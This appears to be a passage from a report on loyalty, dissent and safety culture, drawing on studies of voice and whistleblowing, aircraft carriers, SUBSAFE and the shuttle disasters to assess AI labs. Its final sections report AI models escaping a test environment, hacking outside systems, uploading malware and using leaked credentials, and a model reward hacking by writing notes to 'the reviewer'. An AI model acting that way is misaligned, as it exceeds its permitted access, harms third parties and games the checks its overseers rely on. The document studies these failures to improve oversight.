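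In Jung and Choi's study, feeling supported and having a good relationship with the commander did not predict speaking up. Tedone, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues take a different approach in *See something, say something*, combining 49 studies of employees raising safety concerns and interpreting them through social exchange theory, the idea that people repay an organization that treats them well. If Jung and Choi are right, a lab can't get its members to speak up just by treating them well.

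The cadets' school officially encouraged them to speak up, through online bulletin boards and meetings with supervisors. This probably matters, because among engineers in 42 work groups at a large chemical company, those who identified with their group spoke up more, especially in groups whose members shared the belief that speaking up was safe and worthwhile. Devotion gives people a motive to speak, but they also consider what happened to the last person who did.

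### Objecting to a cherished plan

Researchers distinguish promotive voice, which offers ideas for improvement, from prohibitive voice, which warns about practices that could do harm. Suggesting a faster way to run safety tests is promotive, while saying that a launch should wait is prohibitive. *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (Chamberlin, Newton and LePine, 2017) found that employees who offered ideas tended to have better job performance, while those who gave warnings tended to have worse. This doesn't prove that managers punish warnings, since struggling employees may also see more problems. But an ambitious employee who notices the pattern has a reason to offer ideas and withhold warnings.

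Chamberlin and her colleagues also found that organizational commitment relates differently to the two kinds of voice, so we can't assume that its link with suggestions holds for warnings. Daniel Newton (2018), in *Expanding our Understanding of Constructive Voice*, quotes their conclusion that there was "no obvious pattern" in which factors were associated with each kind. He suspects that part of the explanation is whether someone raises many different issues or keeps repeating one. A researcher who brings up the same three runs at every meeting may persuade her colleagues or lead them to stop listening.

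Devoted members do have one advantage when they object. In Jung and Choi's study of cadets, strong identifiers who spoke up more received better performance ratings from their supervisors (a standardized slope of 0.26), while weak identifiers who spoke up more did not (−0.06, indistinguishable from zero). Colleagues may find it easier to believe that a loyal person means well. That would give her a better chance of stopping a launch, but a lab may also ignore a correct warning from someone less devoted. Jung and Choi caution that the loyal cadets did not necessarily have better ideas.

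This advantage may disappear when the group is proud of the plan. *Redefining Loyalty* (2026), a study of political dissenters, describes how a group can cast people as disloyal even though they object out of deep commitment to it. An engineer who says her lab should not train its next model may likewise seem to oppose its mission, however much she cares about safety.

So commitment helps this kind of objection when a member already believes the plan will damage the group and can defend her objection with the group's own values. It hinders objection when she and her colleagues treat the plan as one of those values, because she is then less likely to see the damage and they are less likely to believe her. Few field studies have separated the two situations. Most voice surveys measure how often people speak up, so someone who suggests ten better ways to organize the test data can score higher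 than someone who once tried to stop a disastrous launch.

### Keeping secrets and reporting to outsiders

Loyal employees may also do wrong on their employer's behalf. Elizabeth Umphress and John Bingham, in *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons* (2011), called this unethical pro-organizational behavior. Examples include exaggerating a product's quality to customers and hiding damaging information from the public. They argued that people who identify strongly with an organization can overlook whether an act is ethical because they are focused on how it helps the organization.

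In field studies that Umphress and Bingham published with Marie Mitchell in 2010, people who identified more strongly with their employer were more willing to act unethically for it only if they also believed strongly in returning favors. Later research has generally found a modest positive link between identification and this behavior. The usual questionnaire asks people what they would do if it helped their organization, and their answers can differ from what they do under pressure.

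This research describes the opposite of prohibitive voice. The same employee might argue fiercely with her manager on Monday about the three odd runs, lose the argument, and help keep them out of a public report on Friday. She would be protecting the lab both times. An executive who sees her argue could easily conclude that devotion has made the lab honest, but customers and regulators would not learn about the runs from her.

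Loyalty and fairness conflict most directly in whistleblowing, which means reporting wrongdoing to someone with the power to stop it. In a set of studies published in 2013, Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young asked people to describe a time when they had reported unethical behavior, or had seen it and kept quiet. Those who had reported it used ten times as many words about fairness and justice as those who had kept quiet, who used twice as many words about loyalty. In an experiment, online workers assigned to write an essay about the value of fairness were more willing to report a fellow worker who had done a poor job than those assigned to write about the value of loyalty.

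*The Power of Moral Concerns in Predicting Whistleblowing Decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) uses a survey of more than 42,000 US federal employees. Moral concerns helped predict who had reported misconduct, even after the researchers accounted for the organization and the situation. Employees who put fairness ahead of loyalty were more likely to report. The survey can't show that these values caused the decision, because people who have reported a colleague may decide afterwards that fairness matters most to them. The essay experiment makes a causal effect more plausible, but its participants didn't have to risk their jobs or friendships.

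Attachment to the organization therefore probably makes outside reporting less likely, although loyalty to something larger could have the opposite effect. Someone devoted to preventing a catastrophe may feel that she owes more to the public than to her employer. This is another reason to distinguish attachment to the mission from attachment to the lab, and for executives who say they want a devoted staff to specify what the staff should be devoted to. Legal protection for whistleblowers would also change the risks of reporting, whatever an employee's loyalties.

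Whistleblowers commonly try internal channels before they go to a regulator or a journalist, so an employee who raises concerns only internally is not necessarily hiding anything. Many concerns also turn out to have an innocent explanation. A loyal employee's preference for internal channels is harmful mainly when the people who receive the concerns do nothing.

### Devil's advocates and scheduled dissent

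If members won't criticize a plan unprompted, a leader can assign someone to do it. Janis recommended appointing a devil's advocate, a member whose job in a meeting is to argue against the favored option. The role makes disagreement respectable, so the person who takes it doesn't seem disloyal.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that an assigned critic could replace a sincere one. She and her colleagues compared the two in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of three kinds of devil's advocate. This was true even when the group knew that the devil's advocate believed the view she was arguing for. In a related experiment, people who heard a devil's advocate thought of more arguments for the position they already held. The legal scholar Cass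 Sunstein makes a similar point about people who argue for a side they don't believe, according to the encyclopedia article *Group think*.

Nemeth argues that sincere dissenters show courage and conviction, which makes others wonder whether they have missed something. A devil's advocate is playing an assigned part, so colleagues can't change her mind and have less reason to think hard about her arguments. Afterwards they may feel they have considered both sides and become more confident in their original plan. At a lab, a monthly "red team hour" in which somebody is assigned to oppose the next launch could easily become this kind of ritual.

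An assigned critic is still better than none in some settings. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that groups using a devil's advocate tended to make better decisions than groups that relied on an expert's recommendation. An advocate who has two weeks and access to the test data may also find a real flaw and begin to object sincerely. Nemeth's groups briefly discussed problems that the experimenters had chosen, and they could not run further tests.

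A lab can set aside time for dissent without assigning anyone an opinion to argue. Before a launch meeting, a manager could ask each of ten reviewers to write down privately the best reason to wait and how seriously they take it, then invite the one with the strongest doubts to speak before any executive does. If each reviewer independently has a modest chance of a real doubt, at least one of the ten will usually have one, so the manager will seldom need to appoint a devil's advocate. If all ten write that they have no doubts, the plan may be sound or they may share a blind spot, so the manager should show the test results to someone who doesn't share the team's assumptions.

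## What high-reliability organizations show, and whether it carries over to AI labs

The most junior sailor on an American aircraft carrier's flight deck can stop all landings without asking anyone. A researcher at an AI lab who finds three odd test runs would probably have to persuade a manager before work stopped. Carriers are the best-known high-reliability organizations, and their crews are strongly attached to the ship and the Navy, so defenders of intense lab cultures can cite them as evidence that devotion and safety go together. But NASA's shuttle engineers and the officers who handled American nuclear weapons were also committed, and some of them explained away or hid serious warnings.

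### How a carrier flight deck works

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) draws on observations aboard several aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a short, moving deck, close to fuel and live weapons. Many of the sailors are about 20 years old, half the senior staff leave each year, and almost the whole crew changes about every 40 months. The ship has a steep formal hierarchy, but events on the deck happen too fast for appeals up the chain of command, so even the lowest-ranking sailor there has "not only the authority but the obligation" to halt flights when he sees a danger. Officers may criticize his judgment later, but they don't penalize him for being wrong, and they often congratulate him publicly if he was right.

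In the earlier model, this rule brings *r*, the chance that leaders act on a warning, close to 1, because the halt takes effect before any leader considers it. It probably also raises *s*, the chance that someone who notices a danger speaks up, because silence would be a breach of duty. However, a halt on the deck may last only minutes, while a lab that let anyone impose a two-week delay would lose two weeks to each false alarm. It could copy the rule with a shorter delay by letting any tester hold a launch for 24 hours while a colleague examines the result.

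The Navy also rewards people who report their own mistakes. Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm described a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent all its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day, the seaman received a commendation at a formal ceremony on deck. The conditional view recommends ceremonies like this one, which honored him for bringing bad news about himself. Weick and Sutcliffe, in *Managing the Unexpected*, call the underlying habit "preoccupation with failure".

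The Naval Safety Command prints similar stories in *MECH*, its magazine for people who maintain aircraft. The magazine describes mistakes such as leaving a screwdriver next to a spinning driveshaft. In another issue, a maintenance officer remembers calling back his own commander's plane in midair, on the commander's last flight before he handed over the squadron, because somebody had reported a missing tool.

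Before flying starts on an aircraft carrier, sailors line up across the deck and walk its length, picking up screws, wire and other debris that could wreck an engine. This walk is scripted and collective, but it isn't strictly a ritual, because it would protect the engines even if nobody felt anything. It probably also reminds participants that a small oversight can kill a pilot, though no study seems to have separated the two effects. A lab could do something similar by having everyone, including executives, spend an hour before each launch reading a random sample of test transcripts. They might find a problem that had been missed, such as a run in which the model deleted its record.

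Crews also check each other's work constantly. A landing plane catches a cable connected to machinery that the crew must adjust for the plane's weight. Separate teams set the four machines by hand, while as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening for anything unusual. By April 1987 the Enterprise had made 250,000 such landings, and Rochlin and colleagues found no record of the ship losing an aircraft because of a wrong setting. But the Navy did not document wrong settings that someone corrected in time, so we don't know how many mistakes the listeners caught.

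More checks don't always make people safer. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* describes how the United States lost an $800 million military satellite in 1999 after someone typed −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476 into the rocket's software. The project had many layers of review, and evidence of the mistake appeared before launch, but nobody understood it. Leveson thinks the many layers made people overconfident. The listeners on a carrier are probably more useful than those layers because each one knows what a normal setting sounds like and is paying attention at that moment.

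Rochlin and colleagues also noticed a weakness in the Navy's devotion. They call it a "can-do" organization that hates to admit it isn't ready, and they cite research suggesting that officers learn this attitude partly through ceremonies and historical examples. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's training to save money, the crew had to finish it during a difficult exercise, and the observers saw higher risks to people and equipment. The same culture that taught junior sailors to stop a dangerous landing thus discouraged senior officers from saying that the ship needed two more weeks.

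Sources disagree about how safe aircraft carriers are. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, but these are totals rather than rates, and better technology must explain part of the fall. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities. It also points out that high-reliability researchers observed carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences.

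Operating safely is harder in combat. *Collisions at Sea & Three Lost Aircraft* (Paradies, 2025) lists what went wrong on one deployment of the USS Harry S. Truman. A cruiser in the Truman's own group shot down one of the carrier's planes, and two more went overboard, one as the ship turned to avoid a missile and the other after a badly maintained cable failed. The carrier also hit a merchant ship. Paradies is a safety consultant writing on a company blog, but the incidents are public knowledge.

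*Organizing for Reliability* points out that the early researchers also studied only parts of larger organizations. They studied flight operations, for example, not the whole ship or the whole Navy. Similarly, a lab's testing team could be very careful while the executives who decide on launches are not.

### The loss of the Thresher and the SUBSAFE program

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off the northeastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan's 2003 testimony to Congress, *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, describes what the Navy thinks happened. The Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests not delay the ship. About 14 percent of those tested were substandard,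 which suggests that there were more than 400 weak joints on board. One or more probably burst and flooded the engine room. Salt water then shut down the reactor, and ice probably blocked the air system that should have brought the submarine to the surface.

The shipyard had therefore found signs of the danger, but the schedule limited how far it looked. The roughly 20 bad joints resemble the three odd runs in the example. If a model deletes its record in three of 200 tests and does so at the same rate for customers, it will delete its record about 15,000 times in a million uses.

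The Navy created its submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, less than two months after the sinking. The program covers only a submarine's ability to keep water out and to recover from flooding. Other programs handle fires, weapons and reactors. Anyone who works on a part SUBSAFE covers must provide what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as signed weld records and test results. Without this evidence the Navy will not certify the submarine, in Sullivan's words, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". Whenever workers reopen a certified system, they must document the repair and sign for it. Amodei praises his staff's faith in one another's motives, but the Navy does not count good motives toward SUBSAFE certification.

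The program also separates safety from production by dividing responsibility among three offices. Program managers handle cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the standards and decides on exceptions, and a safety and quality office audits the work. A program manager who wants to send a submarine to sea must present the evidence to representatives of the other two offices, and any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. At a lab with this system, the manager who wanted to launch would have to explain the three odd runs to people who were not responsible for the launch date.

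Each year, staff at the Navy's engineering command attend mandatory training about the loss of the submarine Thresher. They watch a video and hear a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, while instructors remind them that people were dying as it happened. The training fits the definition of a ritual fairly well, since it is repeated and scripted, and its emotional form matters. But it directs loyalty toward the crews who depend on the staff's work, and staff have rules to follow when they find a problem. Many designers and senior managers also join a submarine's first sea trials, so they share the risk of their own mistakes.

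Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, an average of one every three years. Sullivan said in 2003 that it had never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. In 2005 a certified submarine, the USS San Francisco, hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the submarine surfaced and returned to port.

The earlier losses include primitive submarines from the time of the First World War, so better technology would have reduced the number anyway. The USS Scorpion sank in 1968 with 99 men. Sullivan says that it was not certified and that evidence suggests the program would not have prevented the loss. *Unsafe at any AUC* counts the Scorpion as a covered ship, and adds that the Navy had cut safety work from its overhaul to return it to service faster. If so, leaving it out makes the program look better than it was, because the Navy had put off the safety work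 under the kind of pressure SUBSAFE was meant to resist. The Navy also changed its designs, rules and inspections together, so we can't tell from the record how much the yearly training contributes.

Remembering the Thresher did not keep everyone careful. In the mid-1980s, Navy reviewers found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", and people had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy learned this partly because auditors from an independent safety office, set up in 1985, found discrepancies in the work.

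Even the auditors missed a fraud that began about then. From 1985 to 2017, Elaine Thomas, the director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness tests on steel for submarine hulls. AP's *Metallurgist Gets 2.5 Years for Faking Tests on Sub Parts* reports that this affected about half the steel the foundry made for the Navy. Castings SA's *Metallurgist admits submitting false test results for US Navy subs* counts at least 240 false results and reports that a lab employee uncovered the fraud after noticing altered test cards. There was no sign that any hull had failed, so for more than 30 years the Navy could have taken its clean record as proof that the steel met its standards, which is why a system that relies on documents also needs someone to repeat the tests occasionally.

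SUBSAFE's narrow focus leaves the crew to manage other dangers. In 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville struck a Japanese fishing training ship while surfacing, killing nine people. APSF (2003), an anesthesia safety newsletter, reports that the sonar operator and the flight control technician did not question their captain, although their jobs required them to. It argues that a reliable crew had become unreliable within hours.

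### The Iron Ring and Petrov Day

Canadian engineers also have a ceremony that grew out of a disaster. In 1907 a bridge under construction near Quebec City collapsed and killed 75 or 76 workers. Engineers Canada's *100 years of the iron ring* blames a flawed design and arrogant engineers who ignored or disputed the workers' concerns. Herbert Haultain, an engineering professor, later proposed a ceremony for new engineers, and the writer Rudyard Kipling composed it. Graduates accept an obligation to behave ethically and receive a ring, which they wear on the little finger of their working hand. Engineers Geoscientists Manitoba's *Iron Ring Ceremony* rejects the common belief that the first rings came from the wreckage of the bridge.

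The first ceremonies took place in 1925, and the organizers introduced a revised version a century later, according to the Corporation of the Seven Wardens' *A Brief History of the Calling of An Engineer*. More than 500,000 people have taken part. One engineer told TVO, an Ontario broadcaster, that it felt like joining "a cult or something". The ring may remind an engineer to check a calculation, but a private ceremony led by senior engineers could also strengthen deference to them, and in 1907 the engineers dismissed a danger that the workers had seen.

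There appear to be no data on whether the ceremony makes engineers more careful. A fair comparison would be difficult because so many Canadian engineers take part, and because they also work under licensing laws and building codes.

Petrov Day commemorates an act of restraint on September 26, 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. He later said that his civilian training had helped, and that colleagues with purely military training would have reported an attack. This suggests that someone with a slightly different background protected the group from a shared blind spot.

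LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, marks the anniversary with an exercise. In 2019 it gave 125 trusted users codes that could take down the site's front page for a day, and nobody used them. In 2020 it gave codes to about 270 users. One of them received a message from an account posing as an administrator, which claimed that several selected users had to enter their codes to keep the site up. He entered his, and the front page went down. He had not checked who sent the message, even though the exercise honored a man who had doubted an official-looking alarm.

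The two results don't show that users had become less responsible. If each participant has a 0.5 percent chance of entering a code, by mistake or on purpose, the chance that at least one does so is about 47 percent with 125 people and 74 percent with 270. One careless person was enough to cause the failure, however alert the rest were. A lab faces the same problem when hundreds of employees can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. It would do better to require two people to approve each copy than to rely on everyone's restraint.

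| Practice | What it recalls | When people take part | What it asks of them | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresher training | A fatal sinking | Yearly | Follow detailed safety rules | A strong safety record, but many other changes at the same time |
| Iron Ring | A fatal bridge collapse | Once, with a ring as a reminder | Act ethically as an engineer | No comparison of outcomes |
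| LessWrong's Petrov Day exercise | A nuclear war that didn't happen | Yearly, if invited | Leave the site alone | Results of a game, with no data on decisions elsewhere |

Safety ceremonies can also outlive their purpose. *Organizing for Reliability* retells a story about a gun drill with a step that nobody could explain until a First World War veteran recognized it as holding the horses, which were no longer there. The story comes from a folklore collection, but the psychologist Reason (1997) gives a plausible explanation for such habits. People who act to avoid something frightening feel relief, so they keep doing it without testing whether the danger is still there. If a lab burned an effigy of a deceptive AI every year, its staff might similarly feel that they had dealt with deception.

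### Nuclear command and the shuttle disasters

Scott Sagan tested the optimistic view of high-reliability organizations in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. American nuclear command had money, strict discipline and an obvious reason to avoid accidents, but Sagan found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin, and the pilots of nuclear-armed fighters, believing that war had begun, prepared to take off before an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

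Loyalty made such problems harder to correct. During the same crisis, Sagan reports, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana seriously breached the safety rules by rigging their missiles so that they could launch them on their own. People at the base later altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities. Sagan argued that organizations that isolate and intensely train their members can produce excessive loyalty, secrecy, contempt for outside experts and cover-ups that protect the institution's reputation.

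Defenders of high-reliability theory can reply that the safeguards worked, because none of these incidents led to an accidental nuclear war. But a lucky organization can have the same record as a safe one, and the two are especially hard to tell apart if members hide their near misses.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. Diane Vaughan found that NASA's engineers had seen damaged O-rings after earlier flights and discussed them openly in the formal reviews NASA held before each launch. Each time a shuttle returned safely, they became more willing to accept that amount of damage, and the next review started from the new standard. She called this the normalization of deviance. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance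 in AI Development*, stress that it happens when competent people follow the rules and sincerely believe they are safe.

Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. That was weak evidence of safety, because even if each flight had a 5 percent chance of disaster, there would be a 29 percent chance of 24 safe flights. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the cold could make the seals fail, but they had little data from cold launches. Managers expected them to prove that the launch was unsafe, and overruled them when they couldn't. Under a rule like SUBSAFE's, the people who wanted to launch would have had to show that the seals would work in the cold.

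The same thing could happen with the three odd runs. Suppose the lab launches the model and no customer complains. The next model deletes its record in five of 200 tests, and the team calls this a slight increase over an acceptable rate. Two years earlier, reviewers might have stopped a launch over five such runs, but each decision looks reasonable compared with the one before it. A solemn review meeting would not help if it started from the latest accepted number. The lab could write down its limit before testing begins and require someone outside the project to approve any change.

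NASA made a similar mistake with the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the wing. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and managers had grown used to treating it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not try to get them. The accident investigation board blamed NASA's culture as well as the foam, and found that engineers had again had to prove that the situation was unsafe.

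Dulac and colleagues report that before the accident, NASA sent shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to a launch for the International Space Station, although managers claimed that safety came first. A lab could send a similar message if its office screens showed the days left until a model's release.

NASA had already begun looking for better methods in August 2002 by comparing its practices with those of the Navy's submarine program, and an interim report was ready six weeks before Columbia was lost. Six weeks was too little time to reform a large agency, but the episode suggests that safety knowledge is of little use until it changes who can stop a launch.

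### Which lessons carry over to AI labs

The rules on reporting are the easiest to copy, because a lab doesn't need a complete theory of AI to adopt them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends aviation's "just culture", in which people can report problems without fear of retaliation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the comparison of written policies described earlier, gave Anthropic 90 percent for its commitments to anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, but only 50 percent for its wider risk culture. But a right to report is weaker than the sailor's right to stop flights. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that unless the organization agrees beforehand that a certain kind of concern will be decisive, people will have to argue about it afresh every time.

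Other practices depend on knowing what can go wrong. SUBSAFE's engineers know that water must stay outside the hull, and they can test a joint. Labs understand some dangers nearly as well, such as a thief copying a model's weights, and could require signed evidence for every protection against them. But nobody can list all the ways a model might deceive its testers. Barkett and colleagues point out that engineers could measure damage to an O-ring, while AI researchers often can't tell whether strange behavior is a warning or normal for the system. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), drawing on high-reliability principles, calls for concrete evidence that a danger is absent. The standard is sensible, but a lab that applied it strictly might be unable to certify its most capable models.

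Dulac and colleagues think that high-reliability research applies poorly to any technology its builders don't fully understand. Air traffic controllers keep planes far apart, so they have time to correct a mistake. NASA, by contrast, had granted more than 3,000 waivers that let the shuttle fly with unresolved problems, at a time when the failure of any of just over 4,000 parts could contribute to the loss of a shuttle. In this respect an AI lab resembles NASA more than an aircraft carrier. This is a strong objection to copying the Navy's confidence, but a weaker one to copying its separation of safety from production, which NASA also needed.

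An aircraft carrier's crew learns within seconds whether a landing worked and may set the landing machinery as many as 1,000 times in a busy day. After 250,000 landings without a plane lost to a wrong setting, a statistician could be 95 percent confident that the risk of such a loss was below about 1 in 83,000 per landing. After 12 launches of AI models without a disaster, the same method would only rule out a risk above about 22 percent per launch. Even that calculation assumes the 12 models were equally dangerous, but the latest is probably the most capable. Barkett and colleagues therefore recommend treating past launches as "precedent rather than proof". Labs can get faster feedback by planting faults in their own tests, but some failures may appear only after millions of people use a model.

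AI labs' technology also changes faster. Carriers underwent only a few major changes in nearly 75 years, according to Dulac and colleagues, while a lab may replace its best model within months. Jesper Sørensen's 2002 study of large American companies gives another reason for caution. Companies whose managers strongly shared values had steadier financial results in stable industries, but lost this advantage in volatile ones. Sørensen argued that shared beliefs help people improve what they already do but make it harder to adjust when conditions change.

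Chatman and colleagues found in 2014 that high-technology companies with strong agreement on norms, including a strong emphasis on adaptability, performed better financially over the next few years. But both studies measured financial results rather than accidents, so they bear on safety only by analogy. Adaptability in business can also mean taking risks and moving fast. A lab would instead need to adapt by dropping a favorite test as soon as a new model learns to get around it.

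Commercial pressure, which the Navy doesn't face, makes all of this harder. Barkett and colleagues argue that the burden of proof at AI labs has already shifted from people who want speed to people who want caution. This is plausible, but they infer it mostly from public departures and earlier writing about competition, not from observing launch meetings. NASA had no shareholders and still gave in to schedule pressure, so a lab could not solve the problem just by becoming a nonprofit. It would also have to protect the people who judge safety from the people who answer for the schedule.

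Independent inspection is the condition labs could do most to create, though they can't create it alone. Before two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to oversee. Barkett and colleagues see the same weakness in labs that define, run and enforce their own safety tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests auditing AI developers' safety culture and cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends people to nuclear sites to review documents and ask about employees' attitudes to safety. Few organizations are now qualified to inspect a frontier lab, but *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that independent product-testing laboratories grew once there was enough demand.

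None of this proves that deviance is becoming normal at AI labs. Barkett and colleagues concede that researchers' resignations and revised safety policies could also be signs of organizations learning under difficult conditions. They grant that people at AI labs are far more aware of such risks than people at NASA or Boeing were, though they doubt that awareness is enough. They propose distinguishing learning from normalized deviance by comparing each change in a lab's published safety rules with the events around it. A lab that is learning should change its rules when it discovers something new about safety, while one that is normalizing deviance should loosen them when a competitor gets ahead.

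## How safety decisions and dissent have gone inside the labs

In the labs' short history, some warnings have changed decisions and others have had no effect. In each case, it helps to ask whether anyone noticed the danger, whether they told someone who could act, and whether that person acted. Devotion is only one possible explanation for what happened at each step.

### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

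On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, also signed it. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

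The employees' letter supporting Altman is weak evidence that devotion overrode a safety check. The directors told employees almost nothing about what Altman had done, so the staff had no specific danger to weigh. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded that the firing came from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Employees also had financial reasons to sign. They expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale depended on the company surviving. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so threatening to quit carried little risk. Some may have signed out of love for Altman, and others to protect their shares or avoid being the last holdout.

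Six months later, Sutskever and Jan Leike left with a definite complaint about safety. They had led the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had earlier promised it a fifth of what the company had secured to that point. Altman agreed that they had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team. By Leike's account, people had noticed a problem and argued about it with the leadership for some time, and the leadership had not done enough. Competition for computing power could explain this even if devotion played no part, since product teams wanted the same chips as the safety team.

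That May, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign, though he said the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, but Vox then published company documents that contained it and had his signature. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former staff from them. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and said in July 2024 that it would not enforce them.

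These agreements make former employees' silence before mid-2024 harder to interpret. Someone who didn't criticize a lab might have been content, loyal or unwilling to lose most of their savings.

### Testers who thought the model felt off

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that caused the model to flatter users, praise bad ideas, and encourage people's anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traced the problem partly to a new training signal, based on whether users gave answers a thumbs up, that had weakened the signals limiting flattery.

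Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the launch that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But automated tests looked good, users in a trial liked the new version, and OpenAI had no test for flattery. The favorable results partly reflected whether people enjoyed the answers, and people enjoy flattery. OpenAI gave those results more weight than the testers' impression and launched the model. It later called this the wrong decision. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that loyalty to Altman or a mission had much to do with it.

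OpenAI then promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the measurements looked good. This would help the researcher with three odd test runs, who also has a suspicion but no proof. In the model described earlier in this report, such a rule raises *r*, the chance that leaders act on a warning. It can't help if the warning never reaches them, as seems to have happened at OpenAI a year later.

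### The break-outs of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked into other companies' systems. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote in a letter to Amodei that OpenAI's technical report in August acknowledged that an internal team had seen the models communicating without authorization as early as late May, but that nobody had escalated it. According to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026), other lawmakers joined Casar in questioning the labs, citing a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during some earlier tests.

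Somebody noticed the danger almost two months before the disclosure. The team may have been reluctant to cause trouble, or it may not have understood what it was seeing. Either way, a rule that any unexpected network traffic must be reported to a named person the same day would have helped. After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the model and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. This response was expensive, but the company made it while lawmakers and reporters were watching.

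Anthropic had not noticed a similar problem of its own. It began searching its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. A week later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. An outside partner had built the tests, told Claude that it had no internet access, and left the connection open by mistake. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

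The first of these incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, from January. Casar complained that Anthropic had given no indication in its answers that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Reading individual transcripts more carefully would hardly have helped here, though defenders of intense lab cultures argue that people who care more look harder. The first three incidents involved six of roughly 141,000 runs. A tester who carefully read 1,000 random transcripts would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six. A program that checked a random tenth of all the transcripts would have had about a 47 percent chance of including at least one. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. When it later had a reason to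 search all of them, the search took about a week.

### Problems that Anthropic caught in training

Anthropic's staff did better with dangers closer to their daily work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a February episode in the training of a model called Mythos Preview. Staff saw the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. These were signs of reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the task properly. Anthropic threw away three days of training, changed the tasks that had taught the behavior, and resumed from an earlier point.

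This is the nearest real counterpart to the three odd test runs. Anthropic discarded expensive work to remove the notes, even though they had harmed nobody and someone could have dismissed them as a quirk. It doesn't say who noticed them or whether anyone argued for carrying on, so we can't tell how much courage it took to object. The company also had a commercial reason to act, because customers don't want a model that cheats on their tasks.

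By spring, the company was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April it stopped all changes to the training tasks for about a month and withdrew more than 10 percent of them until staff fixed them. Around the same time, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features.

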